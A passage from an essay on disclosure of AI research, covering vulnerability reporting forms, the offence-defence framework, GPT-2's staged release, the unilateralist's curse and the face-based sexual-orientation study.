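An attack that works against one company's model may also work against its competitors' models. The flaw may also affect products that other companies have built on the model. Those companies cannot repair the model themselves, and a researcher may not know which model a product uses.

Notifying every affected vendor does not guarantee that all of them will act. Piao and colleagues mention an earlier case in which researchers reported a flaw shared by several commercial language systems. The researchers received little response, and most of the vendors did not fix the flaw at the time.

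Reporting a flaw in a downloadable model mainly helps future versions. Nasr and colleagues sent drafts of their paper to the developers of the open models they had studied, including LLaMA and Mistral. The developers could try to reduce memorisation in their next models, but waiting longer to publish would not have fixed the copies people had already downloaded.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, addresses the problem of shared flaws. According to Piao and colleagues, it is among the papers that call for standard reports, legal protection for researchers and a way to pass reports along the supply chain. In June 2026, Longpre and another group of colleagues presented FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form that implements part of this plan.

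Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. They found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect them. A researcher who wanted to warn five companies might therefore have to fill in five different forms.

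The first three questions on the FLARE-AI form are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the form goes on to the affected system, the kind of flaw, the possible harm and any developer policy that the behaviour may violate. Only six fields are compulsory, but a researcher can fill in up to 30.

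The researcher can download the report and handle it privately, or send it to their choice of developers, government agencies, public databases and coordinators such as CERT/CC. FLARE-AI does not keep a copy by default, partly because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Sending a report to many places makes an embargo harder to keep, since any recipient could leak it. If the flaw is still secret, it would be safer to wait before sending the report to public databases. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

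The form also does not give researchers legal protection. For that they need a safe harbour, a vendor's promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow its rules. Longpre and colleagues call such promises essential. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mention AI, but in only 18% of those that do not.

This matters most for flaws shared by several companies' models, because a researcher may have to try the attack on each model to find out which companies to warn, including companies that have promised nothing. Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission for their tests, but a student with no contacts at the company might find permission harder to get. It may be safer to send the report to the other companies without testing their models, and let them check for themselves.

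## Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

A researcher who has warned everyone able to act on a finding still has to decide whether to publish it. Publication may help both people who want to misuse the finding and people who want to stop them. In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe proposed a framework for judging which group gains more. They took the idea of an offence-defence balance from international relations, where it means the relative ease of attacking and defending, and applied it to pieces of knowledge instead of weapons.

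Some AI researchers have borrowed their arguments about publication from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually helps defenders once a patch exists. Whether publishing a new AI method helps attackers or defenders more depends on what each could do with and without the publication.

### What attackers gain

Publication does little harm if attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, a factor Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers might make the discovery themselves or learn of it from another attacker. This is more likely for software flaws than for scientific results, because finding another flaw in a program is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

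Attackers could also get the knowledge because another research group publishes it. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave this possibility out of their framework, because if every group reasons that somebody else will publish soon, they will all publish. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. That is a sensible way to choose a rule for a conference, but it is less helpful to a researcher who knows that a rival is about to publish the same findings, since withholding them after that would protect nobody.

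Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Some will never find the paper or will not understand it, and others will lack the money, data or equipment to carry out the attack. Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers, because the design of a detection system may show them how to avoid it.

### What defenders gain

Defenders may also already know what a paper discloses. Misuse of AI often takes place on large online platforms, whose owners employ many AI researchers and are among the most likely to make a relevant discovery themselves.

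Even if defenders already know the technical details, publication might alert them to the danger. The warning is most useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses and defenders do not know which ones matter. It is much less useful when there is one obvious misuse, such as using voice-copying software to impersonate someone.

For publication to help defenders, the alarm it raises must also lead to work on a defence. Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many more people or organisations would look for a solution after publication, whether an effective one is available, and how much it would cost to spread. Locks, viruses and cloned voices differ from browser flaws in the last two factors. The decision to publish matters more when the possible harm is greater, so a flaw in Facebook matters more than the same flaw in a small website.

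### Attackers in the middle

Publication makes the most difference to attackers who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill a "Goldilocks zone".

The range of attackers who gain from a publication depends on what it discloses. Even very capable attackers gain from reading about a discovery that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made. People with almost no skill gain as well if the attack comes as a program that anyone can run.

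Different parts of a publication can help different people. A new scientific idea mostly helps strong groups that were close to finding it themselves. Code helps weaker programmers, because strong ones could write their own from the paper. A trained model helps people who cannot afford to train one.

This weakens a common argument for publishing, that hostile governments could do the research anyway. Some probably could, but a small gang of fraudsters could not, and there are many more gangs than governments with their own AI laboratories. Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that a group able to rebuild a model from a paper may not be able to think of the idea behind it.

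### A tentative conclusion about AI

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would help misuse more than prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and that this would happen more often than it does when software flaws are published. Their main reason is that useful social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, are hard to patch. They do not estimate the fraction, and they call their analysis preliminary.

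The conclusion covers only security. It leaves out economic growth, scientific progress and the public's ability to see what laboratories are doing. Shevlane and Dafoe expect most of the wider consequences of openness to be good, so a paper could make misuse somewhat worse and still be worth publishing. The main analysis also leaves out accidents and broader effects such as unemployment.

Hagendorff argues for restraint because patches are missing, without comparing the harms and benefits of publication. The framework supplies half of that comparison. It gives researchers a reason to check whether publication would help attackers more than defenders, but it cannot by itself show that they should withhold anything.

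### A simple model

A small model shows how two of the factors work together. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a group of attackers could use a finding, and would cause 100 units of harm if they all had it and nobody had a defence. Without publication, a share q of them would learn of it anyway, and there would be no defence. Publication would give it to all of them, but would also let defenders build protections that prevent a share d of the harm.

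Harm is then 100 × q without publication and 100 × (1 − d) with it, so publication reduces harm only if q + d is greater than 1.

| Example | q | d | q + d | Harm without publication | Harm with publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw with a good patch | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 30 | 10 |
| Social weakness that few attackers know how to exploit | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 30 | 80 |
| Social weakness that most attackers know how to exploit | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 90 | 80 |

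The software flaw and the little-known social weakness have the same q, but publication cuts the harm from the software flaw by two thirds and more than doubles the harm from the social weakness. They differ only because the software flaw has a good defence. A disclosure practice that works well for browser flaws may therefore work badly for voice cloning.

In the third case, even a poor defence is enough for publication to reduce harm, because so few attackers are left to inform. But if the defence prevented only 5% of the harm instead of 20%, publication would raise the harm from 90 to 95. Nobody is likely to know that percentage so precisely beforehand.

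The value of q can be just as hard to judge. Locksmiths had long known the master-key trick, for example, but q depends on how many potential burglars knew it.

If d = 0, publication never reduces harm, and it makes no difference only when q = 1, meaning every attacker would have the knowledge anyway. Hagendorff's argument requires d = 0, where no patch or other precaution exists. Even then, the damage from publishing depends on q. If 95% of attackers would have the knowledge anyway, publication raises harm from 95 to 100, and a modest benefit elsewhere might justify that.

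The model leaves out timing. Defences take time to build, so a software flaw published without warning would cause harm at a rate of 100 until the patch arrived. With an embargo, the rate is 30 while the vendor works on the patch and 10 after publication. Releasing the patch without ever publishing the details would lower the rate to 3 if q stayed at 0.3, because only 30% of attackers would know about the flaw and the patch would stop 90% of the harm they could do. But attackers can now work out many flaws from the patch itself, so q would rise.

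It also assumes that defenders discover nothing for themselves. If they would have prevented 15% of the harm in the third case without the paper, harm without publication would be 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, slightly less than the 80 with publication. A third assumption is that the number of capable attackers stays the same. A finished, easy-to-use tool would increase that number, and harm could then exceed 100.

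Finally, the model leaves out scientific benefits. A method for copying voices might also give a better artificial voice to patients who have lost their own, but that benefit would not change q or d.

### GPT-2 in four steps

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on February 14, 2019, prompted the framework. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could write several coherent paragraphs in response to a prompt. On familiar subjects, about half its attempts were reasonable. It also made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

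OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four possible misuses: misleading news articles, online impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. The company released a small version of the model and withheld the full model, its training data and its training code. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching what people did with each. The sizes below are in parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training. (OpenAI at first gave the two smallest as 117 and 345 million.)

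| Date | Version released | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February 14, 2019 | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 23% |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 50% |
| November 5, 2019 | 1.5 billion | 100% |

The exact date of the last step comes from Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

The term "responsible disclosure" is a poor fit for OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. OpenAI had no vendor to warn, because it had made the model itself and the weakness it worried about was that people believe what they read. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the purpose of the staged release as giving people time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

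OpenAI used the time to share the larger versions with outside partners, and four research organisations agreed to study how people might misuse the model, how biased it was, and whether anyone could detect its output. It also published about 250,000 samples of text from each version so that others could build detectors without the full model.

Some of the results made OpenAI more cautious. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist probably would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extra training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

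Another Cornell result favoured release. Readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI said in November that this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. That is reasonable, but the score measures only how convincing the text is, and a larger model may help spammers in other ways, such as by producing fewer failed attempts.

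### Two students copy the model

In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently been master's students at Brown University, released their own version of the full-sized GPT-2. Neither had worked with language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, the post they wrote with colleagues, put the price of the computing, which Google provided free, at about $50,000. It argued that if the two of them could do it, so could an overwhelming number of other people, and that OpenAI's delay in releasing the model was protecting nobody.

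Gokaslan also told Shevlane and Dafoe that OpenAI's delay was too long. He said that software vendors often get about a month and that OpenAI had taken several.

The replication is good evidence that a small team could rebuild GPT-2 once OpenAI had described it. It is weaker evidence that attackers would have had such a model without any publication, because the students followed OpenAI's paper and adapted the code of Grover, the University of Washington's fake-news generator, keeping most of its settings. In the framework's terms, they showed that published knowledge was easy to apply, which is different from discovering it independently.

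By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had released a full-size model when OpenAI reported this, and some, including the Grover team, had deliberately adopted a staged approach. Groups that talked to each other held back for about six months, until two people with different views released one.

The students' work also had benefits unrelated to security. To train their model, they had to recreate OpenAI's unpublished collection of web pages, and they released the result as OpenWebText. Four years later, it had nearly 500,000 downloads a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

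### The argument that openness is the defence

Commentators disagreed about GPT-2 from the start. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model, arguing that fake media had never been easier to produce and people had never relied more on social media for the truth. The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release. In security, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before a patch exists.

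The best evidence for openness came from *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), which introduced Grover, a model that writes a whole news article from a headline. A detector made from Grover itself was right about whether an article was Grover's work 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best existing detector, apparently because a similar model is best at noticing the traces that a generator leaves. If defenders need the generator to build the detector, keeping the generator private harms them.

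In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Rowan Zellers, the paper's first author, gave two further reasons for releasing the model. The first was that Grover was not yet good enough to do much damage, because a person would still have to guide it to keep propaganda on message. The second was that Grover was cheap to copy. Collecting the data had cost about $10,000 and training the largest version about $25,000, so a serious adversary would train something bigger.

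An adversary who trained a bigger model, as Zellers expected, would have had the advantage, which partly undermines the argument about detectors. When detector and generator were the same size, Grover detected its own articles about 90% of the time. When the middle-sized Grover judged articles by the largest, its accuracy fell to 79.5%, and the smallest scored 71.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Zellers and colleagues nevertheless wrote that Grover was an effective detector even against a much larger generator.

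A weaker model can still help defenders. When a detector was trained on only a few articles from the attacker's model, adding articles from a smaller Grover model to the training data raised its accuracy from around 50% to around 78%. This supports publishing samples or a smaller model at least as much as it supports publishing the largest one.

Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, made two different arguments for openness. Shevlane and Dafoe report that he first criticised OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released CTRL, a slightly larger model, he accepted that there were dangers but said they made openness more important. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* compared the release to information security research, in which defenders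 need access to the tools.

Neither of Socher's positions is foolish, but the second holds only if defenders can do a lot with the tools (a high d in the model above). CTRL also weakened one reassurance about GPT-2, that propagandists would find its output hard to steer. CTRL's users could choose the style and subject with special keywords, and Grover's could specify a headline. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging a line of research by the models it is likely to produce next, as well as by the current model's weaknesses.

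Each release also made the next easier to justify. The Grover team first shared its largest model with more than 30 research teams, then let anyone download it in September 2019, partly because others had by then released large models. OpenAI finished its staged release when larger models were already public, and said it was continuing mainly to provide a complete test case. Shevlane and Dafoe leave other people's publications out of deciding whether to publish because of this pattern.

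### Looking for misuse in 2019

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. People had discussed using the model for spam and phishing, but the company had seen no sign that they had done so. It had seen useful applications, including tools for completing code and correcting grammar, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

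OpenAI could easily have missed some misuse, and it acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. A government running a disinformation campaign is unlikely to discuss its plans in public, and a successful fake review is hard to distinguish from a real one. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of text from the full model, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. In August it had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

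That estimate also suggests a low d for GPT-2. A detector that is right 95% of the time does not prevent 95% of the harm, because platforms have to install it, tolerate its false alarms and keep up with attackers who retrain their models. If d was low, the framework implies that releasing the full model probably helped misusers more than defenders, unless most misusers could have obtained a similar model anyway. But the total potential harm may have been too small for the difference to matter much.

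Researchers at the time disagreed about the experiment's value. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staged release had achieved little for a model so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent.

### How the predictions turned out

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director during the GPT-2 release, reviewed the company's predictions five years later in *Import AI 375* (2024). He wrote that every misuse OpenAI had listed had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out much later, and that the effects had been less serious than he had expected. The most disruptive use so far was the mass production of low-grade text to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed.

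Clark thought he had gone wrong partly by imagining what an "evil OpenAI" would do, when few groups had the skill or resources to act like one. Misuse grew when products such as ChatGPT became simple enough for anyone to use, as one would expect from the Goldilocks zone. Ease of use mattered more than whether a method had been published.

His June 2024 account is an informed recollection without incident counts. It is more persuasive because he criticizes his own side. The FBI's 2025 figures for business email compromise are consistent with it. Victims linked 1% of these losses to AI, and even if that is an underestimate, it gives little support to the idea that machine-written text had already transformed this kind of fraud.

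The advocates of openness were right that people would copy GPT-2 quickly, and apparently right that models of its quality were not very dangerous. The full model became public in November 2019, and no obvious surge in misuse followed. If the nine-month delay had been preventing serious harm, some of that harm should have appeared after the release.

The claim in "Defending Against Neural Fake News" that release would produce a good defence has less support. Grover's detector worked best on articles from models no larger than itself, and later generators were far larger. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 partly to help people detect its output, while warning that detection would get harder as models grew.

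Clark also suspected that withholding the model had encouraged people to copy it to prove OpenAI wrong. That is plausible for the Brown students, who presented their replication as an answer to OpenAI's strategy. It is harder to believe that every group that trained a similar model had this motive, since many had commercial or scientific reasons.

A permanent restriction would have failed anyway, because training became much cheaper. Clark put the cost of training GPT-2 at $100,000 in 2019 and about $500 in 2024, after doubling both estimates to be cautious. By then, hobbyists could train the smallest version in 90 minutes with $20 of rented computing, as Willison noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024). In the model's terms, q rises as the price falls, so withholding a method like this one can only delay attackers. OpenAI gained nine months, and its main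 defence by the end of them was a detector that it did not trust to work alone.

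## The arguments for refraining, premise by premise

A finding with no patch may still be fairly harmless, widely known, or worth publishing as a warning. One of Hagendorff's examples is the poker program Pluribus, which proved stronger than professional players at six-player Texas hold'em in 2019. Its developers released only an outline of the algorithm because they thought the risk of releasing the code outweighed the benefits. Poker players had no patch against it, but they stood to lose mostly money at online card tables.

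To get from a missing patch to the conclusion that researchers should refrain, the argument needs four more premises:

1. Misuse of the finding would do serious harm.
2. Silence would noticeably reduce that harm.
3. The reduction would be worth more than what science and the public lose.
4. Researchers can judge all this before they publish, or before they start.

The q + d model above compares the harm from misuse with and without publication, so it bears mainly on premise 2.

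### Serious harm

Some of the harm has already happened. *The Banality of (Automated) Evil* (Senent and Bueso, 2022) cites a 2019 report that found that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and that all the victims were female. After a journalist in India began to uncover government corruption, someone put her face into a pornographic video. It went viral, and harassment and rape threats drove her offline for several months. She could not have protected herself, since anyone with a photograph of her face could have made another video.

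But researchers have also expected more harm than occurred, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Hagendorff's examples of forbidden knowledge are very unequal, ranging from methods for manipulating elections to Pluribus. He suggests grading them by how many people a misuse would hurt, how soon it could happen, how easily someone could get the knowledge, how much skill the misuse would take, and whether anyone would notice. But he gives no rule for combining these criteria, so two careful people could grade the same paper differently.

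Serious harm does not by itself favour silence either, since a defence that publication makes possible is worth more when the attack is worse.

### "Someone else will publish it"

Researchers who want to publish often deny that silence would help, because another group will soon publish the same thing. Hagendorff has two replies.

One argument for refraining is that behaviour is contagious. A group that leaves a harmful question alone sets an example, while a group that excuses itself by pointing at others encourages everyone to ignore the ethics. The studies cited in support include work on solar panels and diets, where people who copy their neighbours aren't competing with them, whereas a research group that copies a rival's restraint may be beaten to a discovery. GPT-2 is a closer test, and the evidence is mixed. Some groups that replicated the model withheld it, as OpenAI had, but two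 students released theirs to show that withholding it was futile.

His other reply is that big advances are not inevitable, so the objection should be that others will publish with some probability. He is right, and the size of that probability matters a lot. If there is a steady 30% chance each year that somebody else will publish, silence delays publication by nearly three years on average. If the chance is 90%, the average delay is about five months. Three years might be long enough to change how banks confirm payments, but five months probably would not be unless the work had already started.

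Hagendorff partly concedes the objection later in the same text. He writes that other institutes may make the same discovery at the same time, and that it is often only a matter of time before such methods become more available. He concludes that it makes sense in general to prepare society for misuse, but not to restrict what people know.

Shevlane and Dafoe propose that a group choose the policy it would want the whole field to follow. This rule does not require the prediction, but a group that follows it alone may achieve nothing. The rule is most useful when there are few groups and they are in contact, and least useful when anyone with a laptop can repeat the work.

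It can also support publication. Someone applying it to Blaze's master-key attack could reasonably want every researcher to publish such findings, because the lock trade had kept quiet about the attack for decades.

### The unilateralist's curse

Silence is hard to maintain even when everyone means well, because any one person can end it. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of the team think publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. The details soon become widely known.

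Suppose N groups have the same finding and publishing it would be a mistake. Each group has a probability p of wrongly concluding that publication would do good. If their errors are independent, the chance that all stay silent is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For ten groups, each with a 10% chance of error, that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

| Number of groups | Chance that at least one publishes if p = 10% | Chance if p = 1% |
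|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 19% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |

Ten groups would each have to cut their error rate to about 1% to be as safe together as one group with a 10% error rate.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic group decides for everyone, and it is the one most likely to have overestimated the benefits. This can happen even if no one is selfish and the groups are not too optimistic on average. Auctions have the same problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's worth.

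In practice, the errors would not be fully independent, because groups that read the same papers will often make the same mistake. If the groups always agreed, the risk would stay at 10% no matter how many groups there were.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. Groups can do this by sharing their evidence and reasoning, or by leaving the decision to a vote or an agreed authority. A group that cannot contact the others can set a higher bar for publishing by asking how good publication would have to look if everyone else had decided against it.

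Suppose each group estimates the value of publishing with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single group will think it positive about 16% of the time, and at least one of four groups will do so about half the time. Under the assumptions in the paper, four groups do best if each publishes only when its estimate is above 1, instead of above 0. The chance that someone publishes this harmful finding then falls from about 50% to 9%. The loss is fairly small, because a beneficial finding with a true value of +1 still has a 94% chance of being published, compared with almost 100% before.

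Voting can work even better. If ten groups each err 10% of the time and publish only when at least six are in favour, they will wrongly publish about once in 7,000 cases. But the groups have to find each other first, and discussing the finding may spread it. A group can instead try to imagine how the vote would go. In one precedent for deciding together, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which led to guidelines for resuming the work.

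The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one person can prevent publication, so giving everyone a veto would be a poor solution. If a beneficial paper needs the approval of ten reviewers, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 65% chance that at least one will block it.

The most serious objection to the principle comes from history. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought he should not leak them, but he did, and the leak revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear that conformity would have done more good than harm in the past. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them.

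They answer that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed. Scholars may also once have been so deferential that it was healthy to encourage them to act alone. Now that science rewards originality, the curse may be more dangerous. That is plausible for machine learning, where credit goes to whoever posts first. But a lot depends on whose opinion counts. Blaze would probably have kept quiet if locksmiths had voted on whether he should publish, but he might not have if the people who owned the locks had voted instead.

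### What silence costs

An author who is in doubt has good reason to delay, because a paper posted on arXiv cannot be taken back and a delayed one can still be published next year. This argument is weaker support for never publishing, which has larger drawbacks than delay.

Withholding a result makes it harder to replicate. If only a small circle can see the result, nobody else can find its mistakes, and a company might spend years defending itself against an attack that never worked. Hagendorff suggests that research organisations could share sensitive results with each other through trusted channels, as computer security teams do with information about threats. Members could then check each other's work, but they might also share the same blind spots.

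Researchers' careers suffer too. Promotion often depends on a long list of publications, and a doctoral student who withholds their best result may not get the next job. Hagendorff asks how to compensate researchers for the lost reputation but offers no direct way. Senent and Bueso want universities to stop treating the number of publications as a measure of prestige. That would reduce the pressure to publish, but the credit for an important discovery would still go to whoever announced it.

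When researchers withhold findings, the public also loses a warning. Individuals can do little about some dangers, but legislators may be able to act on their behalf. People who rely on an encryption method need to know if it is weak. Hagendorff accepts this argument for intelligence agencies. If an agency has secret ways of learning intimate things about people, he thinks researchers may have a duty to speak openly, so that elected representatives can decide whether the methods are legitimate.

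Withholding research also gives power to those who already have the knowledge. Hagendorff proposes keeping a risky system's code in a secure place and letting authorised people use it over the internet, and he lists the concentration of power in a few organisations as a side effect. Shevlane and Dafoe make the related point that open research lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on. Without that, it is hard to hold laboratories accountable for ethics and safety.

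Finally, the people who keep a secret may benefit from it. Hagendorff notes that a group may be using secrecy as marketing when it shows its result only to selected colleagues or journalists. Kempner and colleagues cite earlier research on companies that kept findings as trade secrets or suppressed those that could damage their earnings. A company may sincerely believe that a paper is dangerous and also have a commercial reason to keep it from competitors.

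### Judging beforehand

Some misuse is easy to foresee. DeepNude turned ordinary photographs of women into fake nude pictures, and its developers could easily have foreseen the problem before they started selling it. They withdrew the software shortly after release, but people could still use it through various websites.

Most cases are harder to judge. Kempner and colleagues observe that nobody can predict the consequences of knowledge before obtaining it. Authors are also poor judges of their own work, because they want to publish it. Hagendorff expects some scientists to play down the risks if journals or institutions assess risks before publication.

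Independent reviewers would help with that conflict of interest, but they may not know enough either. An expert on artificial speech may not know how a bank confirms a payment. Senent and Bueso recommend mixed research groups and ethics committees with members from several disciplines, which seems sensible for papers about people. Reviewing every paper this way would be expensive, so somebody would still have to decide which papers to send for review.

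Premise 4 is harder to satisfy for a rule against research than for a rule against publication, because researchers deciding whether to begin have to guess what they will find and how well the method will perform, while those who have finished the work already know.

### Not publishing and not investigating

If researchers avoided questions that obviously lead to harm, nobody would need to restrict publication. Hagendorff takes this idea from the philosopher Seumas Miller, who called it "collective scientific ignorance". Conferences and journals would have to cooperate by not inviting papers on those questions.

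Not investigating has advantages over keeping a result secret. Nobody can leak a result that does not exist, and no company or government can exploit it while everyone else remains unaware. Not investigating also weakens the unilateralist's curse, because fewer groups are in a position to publish. But these advantages depend on groups refraining collectively. If nine groups stop and the tenth continues, the tenth may end up as the only one that understands the attack. Defenders also lose the chance to find out whether the danger is real.

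Scientists already avoid many topics, though often for reasons unrelated to danger. In the interviews by Kempner and colleagues, 39% of the 41 researchers said they or their colleagues had decided not to pursue or publish something because it went against the accepted dogmas of their discipline. The constraint they mentioned most often was the expectation of punishment.

A drug addiction researcher said that giving cocaine users vouchers for clean urine samples was one of the most effective treatments. The researcher's group had discussed studying it several times but always decided against it because they expected the public to object. A psychologist described a student who could not finish a thesis on sexual harassment at work because companies would not let her ask their employees about it. Both studies could have helped people without giving anyone a new way to cause harm.

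These interviews are more than 20 years old and only one was with a computer scientist, so they are weak evidence about machine learning. But they suggest what could go wrong if a field simply encouraged its members to avoid dangerous topics. The interviewees had learned what to avoid largely from stories about colleagues who got into trouble. Researchers who learn this way may avoid whatever annoys a politician or a sponsor, and carry on with dangerous work that nobody has complained about yet. A useful rule would have to specify which research it covers and explain the harm.

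Senent and Bueso support the idea of forbidden knowledge, although they think "dangerous knowledge" would be a better term. They complain that machine learning researchers are too uncritical about openness, and they want to limit access to large sets of personal data and to ready-to-use code. One model for their approach is the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's production of enriched uranium.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because inspectors can weigh uranium, while anyone can easily copy a file. Their proposal would work best for data that nobody has released yet. They point out that many institutions already make people register before using large databases.

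### Inferring sexual orientation from photographs

In a 2018 study, two researchers trained a program on more than 35,000 photographs of white Americans from a dating website. When given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, the program identified the gay man 91% of the time. For women the figure was 83%.

The program would be much less reliable at picking gay people out of a crowd. In *Author Note*, last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang defend their study and give the example of 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. Of the 100 men the program rated most likely to be gay, 47 were, compared with about seven in a random choice of 100. The other 53 were straight. A government that persecutes gay people could still use the program to choose whom to investigate, and would then frighten or punish straight men as well as gay men.

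Kosinski and Wang say they were disturbed by the result and spent a long time considering whether to publish it. They published it because governments and companies were already trying to read intimate traits from faces, and they believed the people at risk deserved to know. They also say they gave no advantage to anyone with bad intentions, since they used only standard methods and widely available tools.

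In terms of the model above, they claim that q was already close to 1. They mainly cite patents and news reports, which show that some organisations wanted to do this but are weaker evidence that the organisations could. A paper in a leading psychology journal may have convinced people who would have doubted a company's advertising.

Their best example of a useful warning is from 2013, when Kosinski and colleagues showed that a program could infer intimate traits from people's Facebook Likes, which were then public by default. According to Kosinski and Wang, Facebook stopped showing Likes publicly within weeks. It is plausible that the paper caused the change, though the timing doesn't prove it. But Facebook could fix that problem by changing one setting, and nobody can do the same for faces. Kosinski and Wang themselves doubt that even the best privacy laws would protect everyone, so they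 hope for a society in which losing this privacy would not be dangerous. Hagendorff thinks that hope may be naive and recommends more caution.

Some critics attacked the science. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018), in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, noticed that the average faces in the study differed in superficial ways. The average straight woman, for example, seemed to be wearing eyeshadow. Calling Bullshit's *Case Study* rejects the inferences that the program detected features people cannot see and that prenatal hormones caused those features. Kosinski and Wang reply that the dating pictures were not unusually revealing, because the program did about as well on Facebook photographs.

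This dispute matters less for the decision to publish than it may seem. A police force using the program would not care whether it relied on jaws or make-up, though someone trying to avoid detection would, because make-up is easier to change.

Senent and Bueso object to the research itself, arguing that nobody should try to expose people's sexual orientation while it is a pretext for violence and murder in many countries. They also call the study pseudoscientific, because it ignored bisexual people, included only white Americans and reinforced gender stereotypes. These objections are in tension, because the study revealed less that a persecutor could use if the program does not work, and the narrow sample is not the main problem if it does. Both objections could still be partly right, since a government might trust a bad program and hurt the people it picked out.

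They also quote Kosinski as saying that he did not build the bomb and only showed that it exists. He was talking about his research on Facebook data, in an article first published in December 2016, before the face study appeared, so the remark is poor evidence of how he thought about the later work. He and Wang had more than a dozen experts read the manuscript before they submitted it, and Stanford's ethics board approved the research. However, the board's approval is weak evidence that the risk of misuse was low, because under US federal rules such boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge.

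John Leuner later repeated the study with photographs he had collected himself and confirmed the main finding. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) also tested whether the predictions held up when people changed their appearance and whether head angle was related to sexual orientation. According to Hagendorff, Leuner did not reveal where his photographs came from, in order to reduce the threat to gay people. By contrast, Wang and Kosinski posted their anonymised data and code for analysing them.

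Leuner's precaution helped protect the people in his photographs, but it made his work harder to check and would not stop anyone from collecting pictures from another dating site. His study was possible only because the original researchers had published, and if he had failed to reproduce their result, people would have had good reason to worry less.

The case for refraining is therefore mixed. The possible harm is very serious, and people can do little to protect themselves once warned. But it is unclear how much silence would have protected them from organisations that were already interested. A rule against starting such research might have done more, though it would have had to cover accidental discoveries. Kosinski and Wang say they were looking for clues to personality in the backgrounds of profile pictures when they noticed that the faces themselves were informative.

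### Advances in AI capability

Some people worry that a better way to train AI models could lead to very powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them. This risk involves no particular victim or attack.

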